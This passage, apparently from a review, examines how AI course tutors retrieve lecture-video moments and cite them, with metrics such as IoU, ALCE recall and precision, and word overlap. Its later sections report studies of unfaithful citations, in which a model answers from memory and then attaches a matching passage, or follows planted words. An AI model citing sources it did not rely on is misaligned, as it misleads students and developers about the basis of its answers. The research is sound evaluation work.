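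Islam and colleagues acknowledge that ALIVE searches only subtitle text, so a question about a diagram may get an incomplete answer. In *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation*, Tang, Vassar and Renzella (2026) relied on the opposite view, that lecturers usually say the important things aloud, when they built a transcript-only search for an introductory programming course at the University of New South Wales. They also evaluated the results from transcripts, so their study can't show how much the missing code and diagrams mattered.

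### Cutting the transcript into passages

A passage has to be short enough for a student to check quickly and long enough to include a statement and its qualifications. Developers have tried several ways to balance these needs.

The simplest way to cut a transcript into passages is to count characters. Jacobs and Jaschke (2024), in *Leveraging Lecture Content for Improved Feedback*, built a programming tutor at the University of Siegen that uses passages of 512 characters. Each passage repeats the last 64 characters of the one before, so that a cut in mid-sentence does less damage. They call this a simple strategy and suggest cutting by meaning in future. Tang and colleagues count lines of the transcript. For one model, each passage has 12 lines, about 45 seconds of speech, and shares four lines with the next. Kovalev and Kumar (2025), in *CourseTimeQA*, cut by time, with a 20-second window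 starting every 10 seconds. ALIVE joins consecutive subtitles until they cover about 20 seconds.

*CourseBlueprint* (Islam, Manik and Wang, 2026) splits lecture recordings by slide. Its index of 23 lectures has 1,116 passages, each containing what the lecturer said during one slide, about 80 words on average, and a link to the slide's image. This keeps each diagram with the words that explain it. CourseBlueprint uses the index to generate teaching videos, not to answer students' questions. If the best match for a topic has a similarity above 0.78, the video shows the instructor's own slide instead of a generated picture. Islam and colleagues don't report how often the search finds the right slide, so they have an argument for splitting by slide but no measurements to support it.

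The lengths in seconds below are rough where the system counts characters, lines or words, and assume a normal speaking pace.

| Source | Unit | Length | Overlap with the next passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Jaschke | 512 characters | 35 s | 4 s |
| Tang and colleagues | 12 lines | 45 s | 15 s |
| Kovalev and Kumar | Fixed window | 20 s | 10 s |
| Islam and colleagues (ALIVE) | Joined subtitles | 20 s | None |
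| Islam and colleagues (CourseBlueprint) | One slide | 30 s | None |

Any statement no longer than the overlap between passages will always fall whole inside at least one of them. An overlap of 64 characters covers about ten words, and one of 10 seconds covers about 25. The p-value explanation in the invented lecture lasts 30 seconds, so no 20-second window can hold all of it. If 45-second passages start every 30 seconds, one of them would contain the whole explanation about half the time, depending on where the cuts fall. A slide-based index keeps it whole as long as the lecturer doesn't change slides during the explanation.

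None of these studies compares all the methods on the same lectures. Kovalev and Kumar found that starting windows less often made the index smaller but the timing less precise. Tang and colleagues report that larger passages made their results much worse, and that some searches returned nothing. A tutor could also search short passages and then give the model the neighbouring ones, which would keep the links precise without separating the lecturer's definition from the warning that follows it.

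### Searching the passages

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so "p-value" counts for more than "mean" in a statistics course. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and long passages get no advantage merely for containing more words. Keyword search works well for names and technical terms if the transcript spells them correctly. It fails when a student asks about "the chance of a fluke" and the lecturer only said "p-value".

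Embedding search can handle this because the two phrases should have similar embeddings even though they share no words. It returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity to the question, but it is weak at matching short exact strings such as question numbers.

Many systems therefore combine keyword search and embedding search. Tang and colleagues gave keyword search a weight of 0.85 and embedding search 0.15 when they built a search for Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Relying on embeddings alone made the results much worse. Kovalev and Kumar, however, found that embeddings clearly outperformed keywords. The subject may explain the difference, since questions about C programming are full of exact terms such as "malloc", but Tang and colleagues tested only five questions. A developer would do better to measure both methods on questions from the course than to copy either set of weights.

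Reranking is a second, more careful comparison of the question with the passages a search returns. An ordinary embedding search converts each passage to a list of numbers before anyone asks a question. A reranker is a model that processes the question and a passage together to score how well they match, but it's too slow to run on thousands of passages. Kovalev and Kumar ran theirs on the top 50, which took about 0.14 seconds.

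With overlapping windows, the top results may all come from the same half-minute of video. Kovalev and Kumar counter this with a rule called maximal marginal relevance. It picks passages one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

0.6 × (relevance to the question) − 0.4 × (highest similarity to a passage already picked)

Suppose the tutor has already picked the window from 770 to 790 seconds. The next window has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.90 to the first, so it scores 0.528 − 0.36 = 0.168. A passage from a later lecture has a lower relevance, 0.80, but its similarity to the first window is 0.40, so it scores 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32 and the tutor picks it instead. This gives the model more varied evidence, but it can separate two halves of one explanation when the windows are shorter than the explanation.

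Some requests contain no question to search with. Students at Siegen, for example, submit program code for feedback. GPT-4 first identifies up to two concepts that the student seems to be missing and writes a question about each, such as "How does recursion work in Python?" The search returns the four best passages for each question. This extra step delays the feedback, which took about 18 seconds to begin appearing with lecture passages and one or two seconds without them.

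ALIVE uses another clue, the moment at which the student paused the video. A student who types "why is that?" gives the search almost nothing, but the lecturer has probably just said whatever "that" refers to. For each passage the system takes the similarity score d and subtracts a penalty for distance in time:

adjusted score = d − λ × |m − t| / 60

Here m is the midpoint of the passage and t is the moment of the pause, both in seconds, so the penalty is λ for each minute between them. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the student pauses at 800 seconds. The passage from 770 to 790 has its midpoint at 780, a third of a minute away, so its score drops by about 0.003. The score of a passage half an hour later drops by 0.30, which is more than the usual difference between a good match and a poor one. λ therefore has to be small enough that a student can still ask about something from the start of the lecture.

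Islam and colleagues inspected the results for a sample of questions and report that most retrieved passages were relevant and close to the pause. They also report that without the time penalty, the passages were less relevant to that point in the lecture, particularly for short or ambiguous questions. They give no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The method also needs a pause point, which is missing when a student revises for an exam without the video open.

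### Measuring whether the search found the right moment

To test a search, researchers need to know where the answer really is. A person marks the evidence span for each question, and a program compares it with what the search returned. The common measure is temporal overlap, or intersection over union (IoU): the time that the two stretches share, divided by the total time that they cover together. For a passage from a to b and a true span from c to d that overlap,

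IoU = (min(b, d) − max(a, c)) / (max(b, d) − min(a, c))

If the two time spans don't overlap, the score is 0. In the invented lecture, the explanation runs from 12:40 to 13:10, or 760 to 790 seconds. A window from 770 to 790 shares 20 seconds with it, and together they cover 30, so the score is 20/30 = 0.67. A window from 750 to 770 shares only 10 seconds, and together they cover 40, so the score is 10/40 = 0.25. A student who followed a link to the second window would hear ten seconds of something else before the explanation started.

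The score depends on the length of the passage as well as on the search. A 20-second window can score at most 0.67 against a 30-second true span, and it can reach 0.5, a common threshold, only if the true span lasts between 10 and 40 seconds.

A low score can also mean that the search found a different but equally good explanation. Tang and colleagues asked their course's lecturer and three language models to choose clips that answered five programming questions. The models received numbered transcript sections and returned only the numbers, which a program turned into video clips. Students therefore never see text that a model wrote, so the system can't attribute invented statements to the lecturer, though it can still show the wrong clip.

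The lecturer found suitable clips for three of the five questions. On those three, the average IoU with the lecturer's choices was 0.31 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 0.21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.05 for Qwen3.5 with its separate search. Yet when a panel of three language models judged the clips for all five questions, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 4.87 out of 5 for relevance and slightly above 4 for containing enough to answer the question. Lecturers often explain an idea more than once, so a system can score a low IoU by choosing a different good explanation from the one the lecturer chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the judges. The researchers accepted a score only when all three judges were within a point of each other, which limits Gemini's bias towards its own clips but doesn't remove it.

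Tang and colleagues conclude that the two commercial models chose more material than the lecturer did. This is less certain than the overlap scores because it depends on precision (the share of the model's choice that the lecturer also chose) and recall (the share of the lecturer's choice that the model found). The paper defines both correctly in words, but its printed formulas swap the denominators. If the researchers calculated the figures from those formulas, the models actually chose less material than the lecturer did. The mistake doesn't affect IoU, which stays the same when the two selections are swapped.

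The lecturer left two questions unanswered, but both commercial models returned clips for them, even though the instructions allowed the models to return nothing. For a question about inserting a node into a linked list, the judges considered the clips sufficient. For the other, about finding and fixing a memory leak, they rated the clips relevant (4.33) but insufficient (2.33), because the lectures covered how to allocate and free memory but not how to track down a leak. A student who watches those clips can see that they don't answer the question. If a tutor gave the same clips to a language model and asked for a written answer, the model could fill in the rest from its training data.

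The researchers also released the clip finder, running on an earlier Gemini model, to a class of 903 students. It handled 343 requests over seven weeks. Students rated only 21 of the results, too few to show how often it found the right moment. Nineteen of those ratings were favourable.

### CourseTimeQA

CourseTimeQA is a larger test of the whole process, from question to answer. Kovalev and Kumar collected 52.3 hours of openly licensed lecture videos from six courses and cut them into 18,828 windows. GPT-4.1 drafted questions, people checked and edited them, and annotators marked the evidence spans and wrote short reference answers. This produced 902 questions. The researchers trained each method that needed training on five courses and tested it on the sixth, so the results show how it would handle a course it had not seen. Model-drafted questions may be clearer than those of real students,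 who write things like "P2 Q10".

The table shows three of the measures. Top 1 is the share of questions for which a relevant passage came first, and top 10 is the share for which at least one came in the first ten. The ranking score, nDCG@10, gives credit for relevant passages in the first ten, with more credit for higher places, and equals 1 for a perfect order.

| What the search used | Top 1 | Top 10 | Ranking score |
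|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript keywords | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Transcript embeddings | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Both, with reranking | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Video frames only | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Transcript and frames, with reranking and varied results | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The last row is Kovalev and Kumar's own method, which combines the transcript of each window with four frames from the video, so a slide or diagram can help the search find a passage. Frames alone did about as well as the best transcript-only methods, which suggests that much of what the questions asked about was visible on the screen. Frames helped more in courses with many diagrams, while the transcript mattered more in courses built around discussion. Even with the best method, the first result was wrong for almost half of the questions. A tutor that gives its model ten passages is therefore much less likely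 to miss the right one than a tutor that gives it only the first.

Transcription errors made the search worse. Kovalev and Kumar divided the questions into four equal groups by the word error rate of the transcripts. From the cleanest group to the noisiest, the ranking score fell from 0.78 to 0.68 for a transcript-only search and from 0.88 to 0.79 for their own method. Adding frames raised the score at every level of noise but did little to reduce the drop. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as more specialised vocabulary in the lectures with noisier transcripts.

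Finding the exact moment was harder than finding something relevant. Only 39 percent of top results overlapped the true span with an IoU of at least 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3 the figure was 55 percent, and for 61 percent of questions at least one of the first five results reached 0.5. The fixed windows account for some of the misses, since spans shorter than 10 seconds or longer than 40 can't reach 0.5 however good the search is. Kovalev and Kumar don't give the lengths of the spans, so it's unclear how many misses this explains. In practice, a link will often take a student close to the explanation rather than directly to it.

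The researchers then had a language model answer the questions from the retrieved passages. The hallucination rate was 0.14 with a transcript-only search, 0.10 with a simple average of transcript and frame embeddings, and 0.08 with their full method. The language model was the same each time, so the improvement came from the search.

To measure this rate, two people examined a sample of 200 questions and answers. They labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted by the retrieved passages, and the rate is the share of claims in the last two groups. They disagreed on 8 percent of the claims before settling their differences, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.78 out of 1. Because they judged claims against the retrieved passages and not the whole course, a better search can lower the rate in two ways. The model may make up fewer claims, or it may write the same claims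 as before, but the retrieved passages now include evidence for them. Both improve a tutor, since the student gets a link that supports the claim, but the study doesn't separate them, so a lower rate doesn't by itself show that the model makes up less.

Kovalev and Kumar also calculated a support rate automatically. A program split each answer into claims, found the stretch of evidence that shared the most characters with each claim, and counted the claims that matched. The rate rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Matching characters is a crude test, because "this is the probability that the null is true" shares nearly all its characters with the lecturer's denial of it. The human ratings are therefore better evidence that the answers improved.

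Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model first released in 2023, wrote the answers, which averaged only 38 tokens, or two or three short sentences. Longer answers would give a model more room to add unsupported claims. Kovalev and Kumar also gave the same passages to three larger models. GPT-4.1 had a hallucination rate of 0.06, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had 0.07. In this test, a better search reduced the rate by 0.06, and a stronger model reduced it by at most another 0.02. All of these models are now old, so the study can't show whether the search would matter as much with a current one.

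## Linking each statement in an answer to a moment in a lecture

A search gives the language model several passages, each with its start and end time, but a student needs to know which passage supports which statement. Developers link statements to passages in three ways. The model can write citation markers as it answers, a separate program can look for evidence once the answer is complete, or the tutor can require the model to quote its sources exactly and have software confirm that each quotation appears in them.

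### Markers written with the answer

The most direct design is to number the retrieved passages and tell the model to put the right number after each statement. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, typically gave the model five passages of 100 words, an instruction and two worked examples. In a course tutor, software replaces each number with a link to the start time stored with that passage. Because the model writes a passage number instead of a time, it can't make up a time that isn't in the recording, although it can pick the wrong passage.

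Alan, an AI tutor at the University of Toronto, gives a GPT-4-class model the best-matching excerpts from slides, lecture transcripts, lab instructions and other files, and the model inserts citations to them as it writes (Seshadri, Berrachid and colleagues, *Alan*, 2026). Students see clickable citations in the text and a list of sources below it. In early 2025, 251 of the 453 students in a first-year programming course registered for Alan, which logged 2,217 queries. One student liked the links to course materials, "especially timestamps to lecture recordings". Seshadri and colleagues did not measure how often the cited material supported the statements citing it.

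In *Textbook-Embedded Virtual Teaching Assistant That Answers CS1 Questions With Verifiable Citations*, Han and Emara (2026) checked the references of another Toronto programming tutor, called the Virtual Teaching Assistant. Its model fills in separate fields for the answer and for the chapter and section that support it, and software turns the section names into links to the course textbook. A teaching assistant judged 93 percent of the answers accurate and the references correct in 89 percent of cases. If both figures count the same answers, at least 4 percent were accurate but had a wrong reference. A textbook section covers much more material than a moment in a lecture, so a tutor that links to recordings may be correct less often.

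This design is fast because it needs only one pass through the model, but it depends on the model following the citation format, as *C²-Cite* (2026) points out. Gao and colleagues found that the original LLaMA models, which were not trained to follow instructions, could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong passage or none.

### Evidence found in a second pass

Alternatively, the model writes the whole answer without citations. A program then splits it into statements, searches the passages again for each one, and attaches the best match. The second search uses the statement itself, so it can find evidence that a search on the student's question missed. This approach also works with any model. Some methods also use extra computing to examine the model's internal activity for signs of which passage it drew on.

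A program that always attaches the best-matching passage to a statement will do so even when no passage supports it. In the invented statistics lecture, a second pass would probably link claim B (a 3 percent chance that the null is true) to 12:40, where the lecturer denies it in similar words. To avoid this, the program has to check whether the passage supports the statement after finding it.

### Exact quotations

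TAUDT, the Tel Aviv tutor that answered the question about overclocking, builds its links from quotations. The search returns five passages of 1,000 characters, each about 70 seconds of speech if it comes from a lecture. The tutor then works through these steps:

1. One call to GPT-4o selects the passages that are most relevant to the question.
2. A parallel call writes an extra passage, using both the retrieved material and the model's general knowledge.
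3. Another call merges the two results into one answer, with an instruction to prefer the course where they conflict.
4. Software finds the quotations in the answer and matches each one to a retrieved passage.
5. For a lecture passage, the software looks up the time in the video's subtitle file and creates a link that opens the recording there.

In a pilot with 2,107 queries, the tutor failed to answer 21.31 percent. The fourth step caused 85.39 percent of those failures, or about 18 percent of all queries, because the software couldn't match the quotations. Reicher and colleagues list possible causes, including answers without direct quotations, inconsistent formatting and wording that differed from the source. A correct answer can fail for any of these reasons. For instance, if a transcript has "GASB" where the lecturer said "fugacity" and the model quotes the sentence with the correct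 word, an exact match will reject the quotation. After several upgrades during the semester, the tutor was answering 90 percent of queries by the exam period. Reicher and colleagues also designed a score that compares the tutor's references with the lecturer's, but they report no values for it, so it's unclear how often the links led to the right evidence.

*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict quotation rule in a different setting, testing whether videos made by AI agents teach their subject. It uses 404 multiple-choice questions, drawn from the source material for 34 lessons and explanations of research papers. A grader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, watches only the finished video and either picks one of four answers or reports that the video doesn't cover the question. Because a strong model could answer many of the questions without watching the video, the grader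 must support each answer with a timestamped quotation from it. The benchmark compares spoken quotations with a Whisper transcript and on-screen quotations with the video frames. If the evidence fails this check, the answer counts as "not covered", even if it is correct.

In a course tutor, this rule would probably stop claim C, about Fisher and the 5 percent threshold. C is true, and the model may well have learned it in training, but the lecture contains no sentence about Fisher to quote. The rule is less effective against B. The lecturer said "this is not the probability that the null is true", so the words "the probability that the null is true" appear in the transcript at the right time. A model could quote only those words and pass the check with an answer that contradicts the lecturer. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this error, but a model could still quote a whole sentence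 to support a claim that doesn't follow from it.

In Diao and colleagues' test, only 2 of the 3,425 answers that picked an option were wrong. A grader with prior knowledge of the subject would rarely pick a wrong option even without supporting quotations, so the low error rate doesn't show that the quotations supported the answers.

### A real quotation can accompany a wrong answer

Shapiro and Lindemann, who built CourseChat, treat three things as separate checks:

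- **Source selection:** whether the search found suitable passages.
- **Citation resolution:** whether each citation leads to a real passage in the course.
- **Fidelity:** whether the explanation keeps the passage's meaning.

An answer that gives claim B and cites 12:40 passes on source selection and citation resolution but fails on fidelity.

The test of exact quotation used twelve fixed cases. Each case specified the student's question, the earlier conversation and the source passages, so a failed search couldn't affect the result. The model had to return a list of sources with exact quotations, followed by its answer. Software then checked the format, the identity of each source, the text of the quotations and the source numbers in the answer. If any check failed, the student would receive a standard message about missing evidence instead of the answer.

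Nine of the twelve answers passed, and one of them was materially wrong. The source described a benefit of holding cash that depended on certain conditions, but the answer presented it as guaranteed. The software withheld the other three answers. Two of those cases lacked evidence, but the third was a follow-up question that the model could have answered from its sources. Twelve cases are too few to estimate error rates, but they show that an exact-quotation check can pass a wrong answer and can withhold an answer when the sources contain one.

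The new setup did better than the existing tutor on five cases, worse on three and about the same on three, with a mixed result on one. It also used a larger model and a different prompt, so these differences can't be attributed to the quotation check. Shapiro and Lindemann never put the new setup into service.

The existing tutor had a similar problem. In a review of ten textbook questions chosen to expose weaknesses, every citation led to a real passage, but only three answers were fully supported. Two contradicted their sources, one was partly supported, and in four cases the search missed available evidence.

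### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues introduced two measures of whether cited passages support an answer, as part of a benchmark called ALCE. Both use a trained model to compute φ(P, s), which equals 1 if the model judges that the text P entails the statement s and 0 otherwise. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement.

**Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support. If C is the set of passages cited for a statement s, then

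recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

The recall of an answer is the average over its statements.

**Citation precision** is the share of citations that are useful. A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. An answer's precision is the average of its citations' scores.

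The p-value answer makes four claims, and the lecture supports only A, the definition. If each claim is its own sentence, the scores depend on which sentences have citations:

| Version of the answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D all cite 12:40 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only A and B cite 12:40 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| As above, but A also cites a passage about exam rooms | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The answer contains only A, citing 12:40 | 1 | 1 |

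Removing the misleading citations from C and D doubles precision. Recall stays the same because a statement with no citation scores 0. The extra citation on A lowers precision because the exam-room passage adds nothing. A tutor that labelled C as general knowledge, as TAUDT does, would also get no recall credit for it, even though the label is accurate.

The score also depends on how the answer is divided into sentences. If the model had written A and B as one sentence, it would score 0, even though half of it is supported. Precision can also penalize citations that give only partial support. Suppose A cites both the explanation at 12:40 and a later recap in which the lecturer says only that p-values assume the null hypothesis is true. The recap doesn't support all of A, and the explanation is enough without it, so ALCE marks the recap as irrelevant, although a student might find it useful.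 Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their human judges gave credit for partial support, and the automatic test agreed with them on 77.6 percent of precision decisions, compared with 85.1 percent for recall.

An answer that simply copied the top passage and cited it would score almost perfectly on both measures, even if it was a poor answer. ALCE therefore also measures fluency and whether the answer is correct and complete.

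Selecting answers by one of these scores can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On a sample of factual questions whose answers people also judged, this raised automatic recall from 75.3 to 83.9 percent, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7 to 79.3 percent. A tutor's developers should therefore test the final answers with a different check from the one that selected them.

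### Comparing markers with a second pass

In ALCE's first results, citing while writing did much better than adding citations afterwards. On the same kind of factual question, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6 percent when it cited as it wrote, but 26.7 percent when it answered from memory and a second pass added the citations. The comparison is uneven, though, because the model answering from memory had not seen any passages. Gao and colleagues found that its answers were often correct but unlike anything in the retrieved text, so the second pass had little to match.

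*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a fairer comparison, in which the answers stayed the same. Two large models wrote answers with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and used a much smaller model, Granite 3.2 8B with extra training for citation, to add new ones. The table gives the ALCE scores in percent.

| Model that wrote the answers | Model that added the citations | Recall | Precision |
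|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | The same model | 61.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Granite 3.2 8B | 54.8 | 65.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | The same model | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 3.2 8B | 54.3 | 69.5 |

The second pass left more statements without full support, but more of the citations it added were useful. In a course tutor, that would mean fewer misleading links but more statements without adequate evidence. The difference may come from Granite's training rather than the timing of the citations.

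Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend adding citations in a second pass, after the answer is written, for most high-stakes uses. They compared four second-pass methods with four that cite while writing, on four datasets, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. On ALCE's questions, the most elaborate second-pass method included 75 percent of the reference citations, while its cite-while-writing counterpart included 37 percent. Two librarians found that 78 percent of answers from the second-pass methods were fully supported, compared with 69 percent from the others. Citations that were fabricated or came from outside the reference collection were common with both types, at 37 percent for second-pass methods and 41 percent for those that cite while writing.

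Their results are hard to compare with ALCE's because they define recall as the share of reference citations that the system finds. They define "coverage" in nearly the same words, but the two measures must differ. On one dataset, a method that cited while writing had 27 percent coverage, yet the harmonic mean of its precision and recall was 94 percent, which requires a recall of at least 89 percent. The methods also differed in how they searched for and checked evidence, so the results don't isolate the effect of citing later. The safest conclusion for a tutor's developers is that either design can work and that both need testing on the course's own lectures.

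### Citation correctness and citation faithfulness

Citation recall and precision both measure citation correctness, which means that the cited passage supports the statement. Citation faithfulness also requires that the model actually relied on the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

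- The passage was among those that the model received.
- The passage supports the statement.
- The passage had a causal influence on the statement.

A faithful citation is therefore always correct, but a correct one may not be faithful. (Other researchers often use "faithfulness" for support alone, as in the faithfulness rule of Valjakka and colleagues.)

In Wallat and colleagues' example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin". One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model got its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If it answered from training and then cited the first document because it matched, the citation is correct but not faithful. If it cited the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither correct nor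 faithful. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for when a model produces an answer from memory and then finds a passage to attach to it.

A citation is faithful if the model used the cited moment in the lecture to write the statement. Readers can't tell whether a correct citation is also faithful, because the answer and citation look the same either way. Adding citations in a second pass isn't designed to make them faithful, because the evidence is picked after the model has written the answer. Citation markers that the model writes with the answer can be faithful, but nothing guarantees it.

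### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations were faithful by changing passages that should not matter. If a model cites a passage because it actually relied on it, adding irrelevant text to another passage shouldn't change the citation. They used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to cite retrieved documents, and questions people had typed into Google. After the model answered, they took a short phrase for which it had cited a document, usually two to four tokens long, and added it to the end of a different document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

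The model did so in 12 percent of cases when the phrase was in a random document, 55 percent when it was in a document the model had cited for something else, and 57 percent when it was in a document the model had considered relevant but not cited. These percentages count only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

The paper's summary describes this result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 percent of citations. That figure is how often a citation moved after the researchers planted matching words, in the condition where it moved most often. It doesn't measure how many of a model's everyday citations are unfaithful, and the experiment tested only one model.

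In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a control, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model received five passages and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence in the answer and added them to a passage the model had not cited for that sentence. They ran the model again, found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original, and checked its citation.

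In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

A citation might also move for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a run in which they had planted nothing:

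attributable rate = P(cites the altered passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In their main test, the second term is zero by design, because the input without the four words is identical to the original and the model always gives the same output for the same input. They had also selected a passage that the original sentence didn't cite.

The control matters most when the altered passage already has a citation elsewhere in the answer. If any citation to that passage counts, the rate is 79 to 90 percent with planted words and 100 percent without them, because the researchers chose passages that the model had already cited. The high rate with planted words therefore doesn't show that those words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the planted phrase, so their 55 percent figure doesn't necessarily have this flaw, but they did not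 run a control.

The table shows the attributable rate, in percent, for Qwen and for three search agents that other researchers had trained from it.

| Dataset | Passages from | Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
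| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan put Qwen's rate on Wikipedia material at about one citation in seven. That matches the results for Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate across all three Wikipedia datasets is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower, so the result depends strongly on the material. None of the datasets contains lecture transcripts, so the rate for a course tutor could be higher or lower than any of these.

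The three agents learned through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. The reward doesn't depend on which passage the model cites, and the training didn't detectably improve faithfulness. R-Search had a higher rate than Qwen on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth.

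Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they could reliably detect a change of about 7 percentage points. That is half of Qwen's rate on Natural Questions, so they could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. They also gave the agents a fixed set of passages, although the agents had learned to run their own searches, so the result may not hold for agents that search for themselves. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words, but they have not tried it.

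The model may have moved its citations because it was following its instructions rather than post-rationalizing. It was told to answer only from the passages, and a passage does contain some of the evidence once the researchers have added words from the claim to it. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it applies. The planted words also always came at the end of the passage, and that position might itself attract citations. The test can miss unfaithful citations as well, because a model that answers from memory and then picks the best passage will pass without being affected by the planted words. The rates are therefore stronger as evidence that matching words can attract a citation than as estimates of how many citations are unfaithful.

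### Whether a student needs citation faithfulness

Citation correctness is enough for a single statement that someone has properly checked. Suppose the tutor links claim A to 12:40, and the student listens to the lecturer's explanation there and sees that it supports the claim. It makes no difference to her whether the definition came from the lecture or from the model's training, because she has the evidence and the lecture is a better authority on the course than the model's internal workings.

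Wallat and colleagues reply that checking is often difficult. In law and medicine, their main examples, a reader may need expert knowledge to judge whether a complex document supports a statement. Students face a similar difficulty because they are still learning the subject. A student who finds the words "the probability that the null is true" at 12:40 may take them as confirmation of B if she doesn't yet understand the lecturer's point. However, the citation in that case is incorrect, and a good correctness check would catch it without any information about how the model reached its answer.

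The planting experiments are relevant to students mainly because, even without planted phrases, lecturers repeat the same words when they introduce a topic, ask the class a question, reject a misconception and summarise. If shared wording makes a passage more likely to be cited, some links will lead to a moment when the lecturer mentions a claim without supporting it.

Faithfulness matters more to the people who build and test a tutor, who need to know how it will behave on questions they haven't checked. A model that answers from memory and adds citations afterwards can score well as long as the lecture agrees with common knowledge. It is likely to fail where the lecturer uses unusual notation, corrects a popular mistake (such as the equal-time explanation of lift) or changes a deadline. Developers who test only ordinary textbook definitions could see high citation recall and miss these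 failures.

Developers can test directly whether a model relied on the passage it cites. Wallat and colleagues propose altering the relevant information in the passage. A model that relies on it should then change its statement or use different evidence. In the statistics course, a developer could edit a copy of the transcript so that the p-value is 0.04 and the lecturer says "4 percent", then ask what the lecturer's p-value was and what it meant. If the tutor still answers 0.03 and 3 percent while citing the edited passage, the citation is neither correct nor faithful. The model shouldn't be able to work out the number from the question, as it could if a student asked about p = 0.03. The developer would also need to remove other passages that contain the original figure, because the model could legitimately use those instead.

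## Measuring how similar an answer is to the lecture

An answer drawn from a lecture should use many of the lecturer's terms, or at least express the same ideas, while an invented answer will often differ from anything the lecturer said. A program can quickly score how similar an answer is to the lecture, without anyone marking the answers first. The score depends heavily on how the program measures similarity and which texts it compares.

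### Counting shared words

The simplest measures count the words that an answer and its source have in common. Let O be the number of shared words. If a word occurs more often in one text than in the other, the smaller count applies. Then

precision = O / (number of words in the answer)

recall = O / (number of words in the source)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision matters most for grounding because it is the share of the answer's words that appear in the source. Recall is the share of the source's words that appear in the answer, so it will be low when the answer is much shorter than the source. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

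Suppose the 28-word transcript of the invented statistics lecture reads: "If the null were true, data at least this extreme would turn up 3 percent of the time. This is not the probability that the null is true." The table compares claims A to D with this transcript. The comparison ignores capitals and punctuation, treats numbers as words, counts only exact matches and leaves out D's explanation in brackets. The last column gives precision for two-word sequences that fall within a single sentence.

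| Claim | Words | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 | Two-word precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the definition | 18 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| B: "a 3 percent chance that the null is true" | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| C: Fisher and the 5 percent threshold | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0 |
| D: the invented recommendation | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 |

A scores highest, as it should. B scores second highest, even though the passage contradicts it, because all of its words except "there", "a" and "chance" appear in the passage. C shares "percent" and two uses of "the" with the passage, and D shares only "the".

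Some programs skip common words such as "the", "is" and "that". This lowers C's precision to 1/7 and D's to zero, but raises B's to 4/5. Matching longer sequences is a stricter test. Only one of B's seven five-word sequences, "that the null is true", occurs in the passage.

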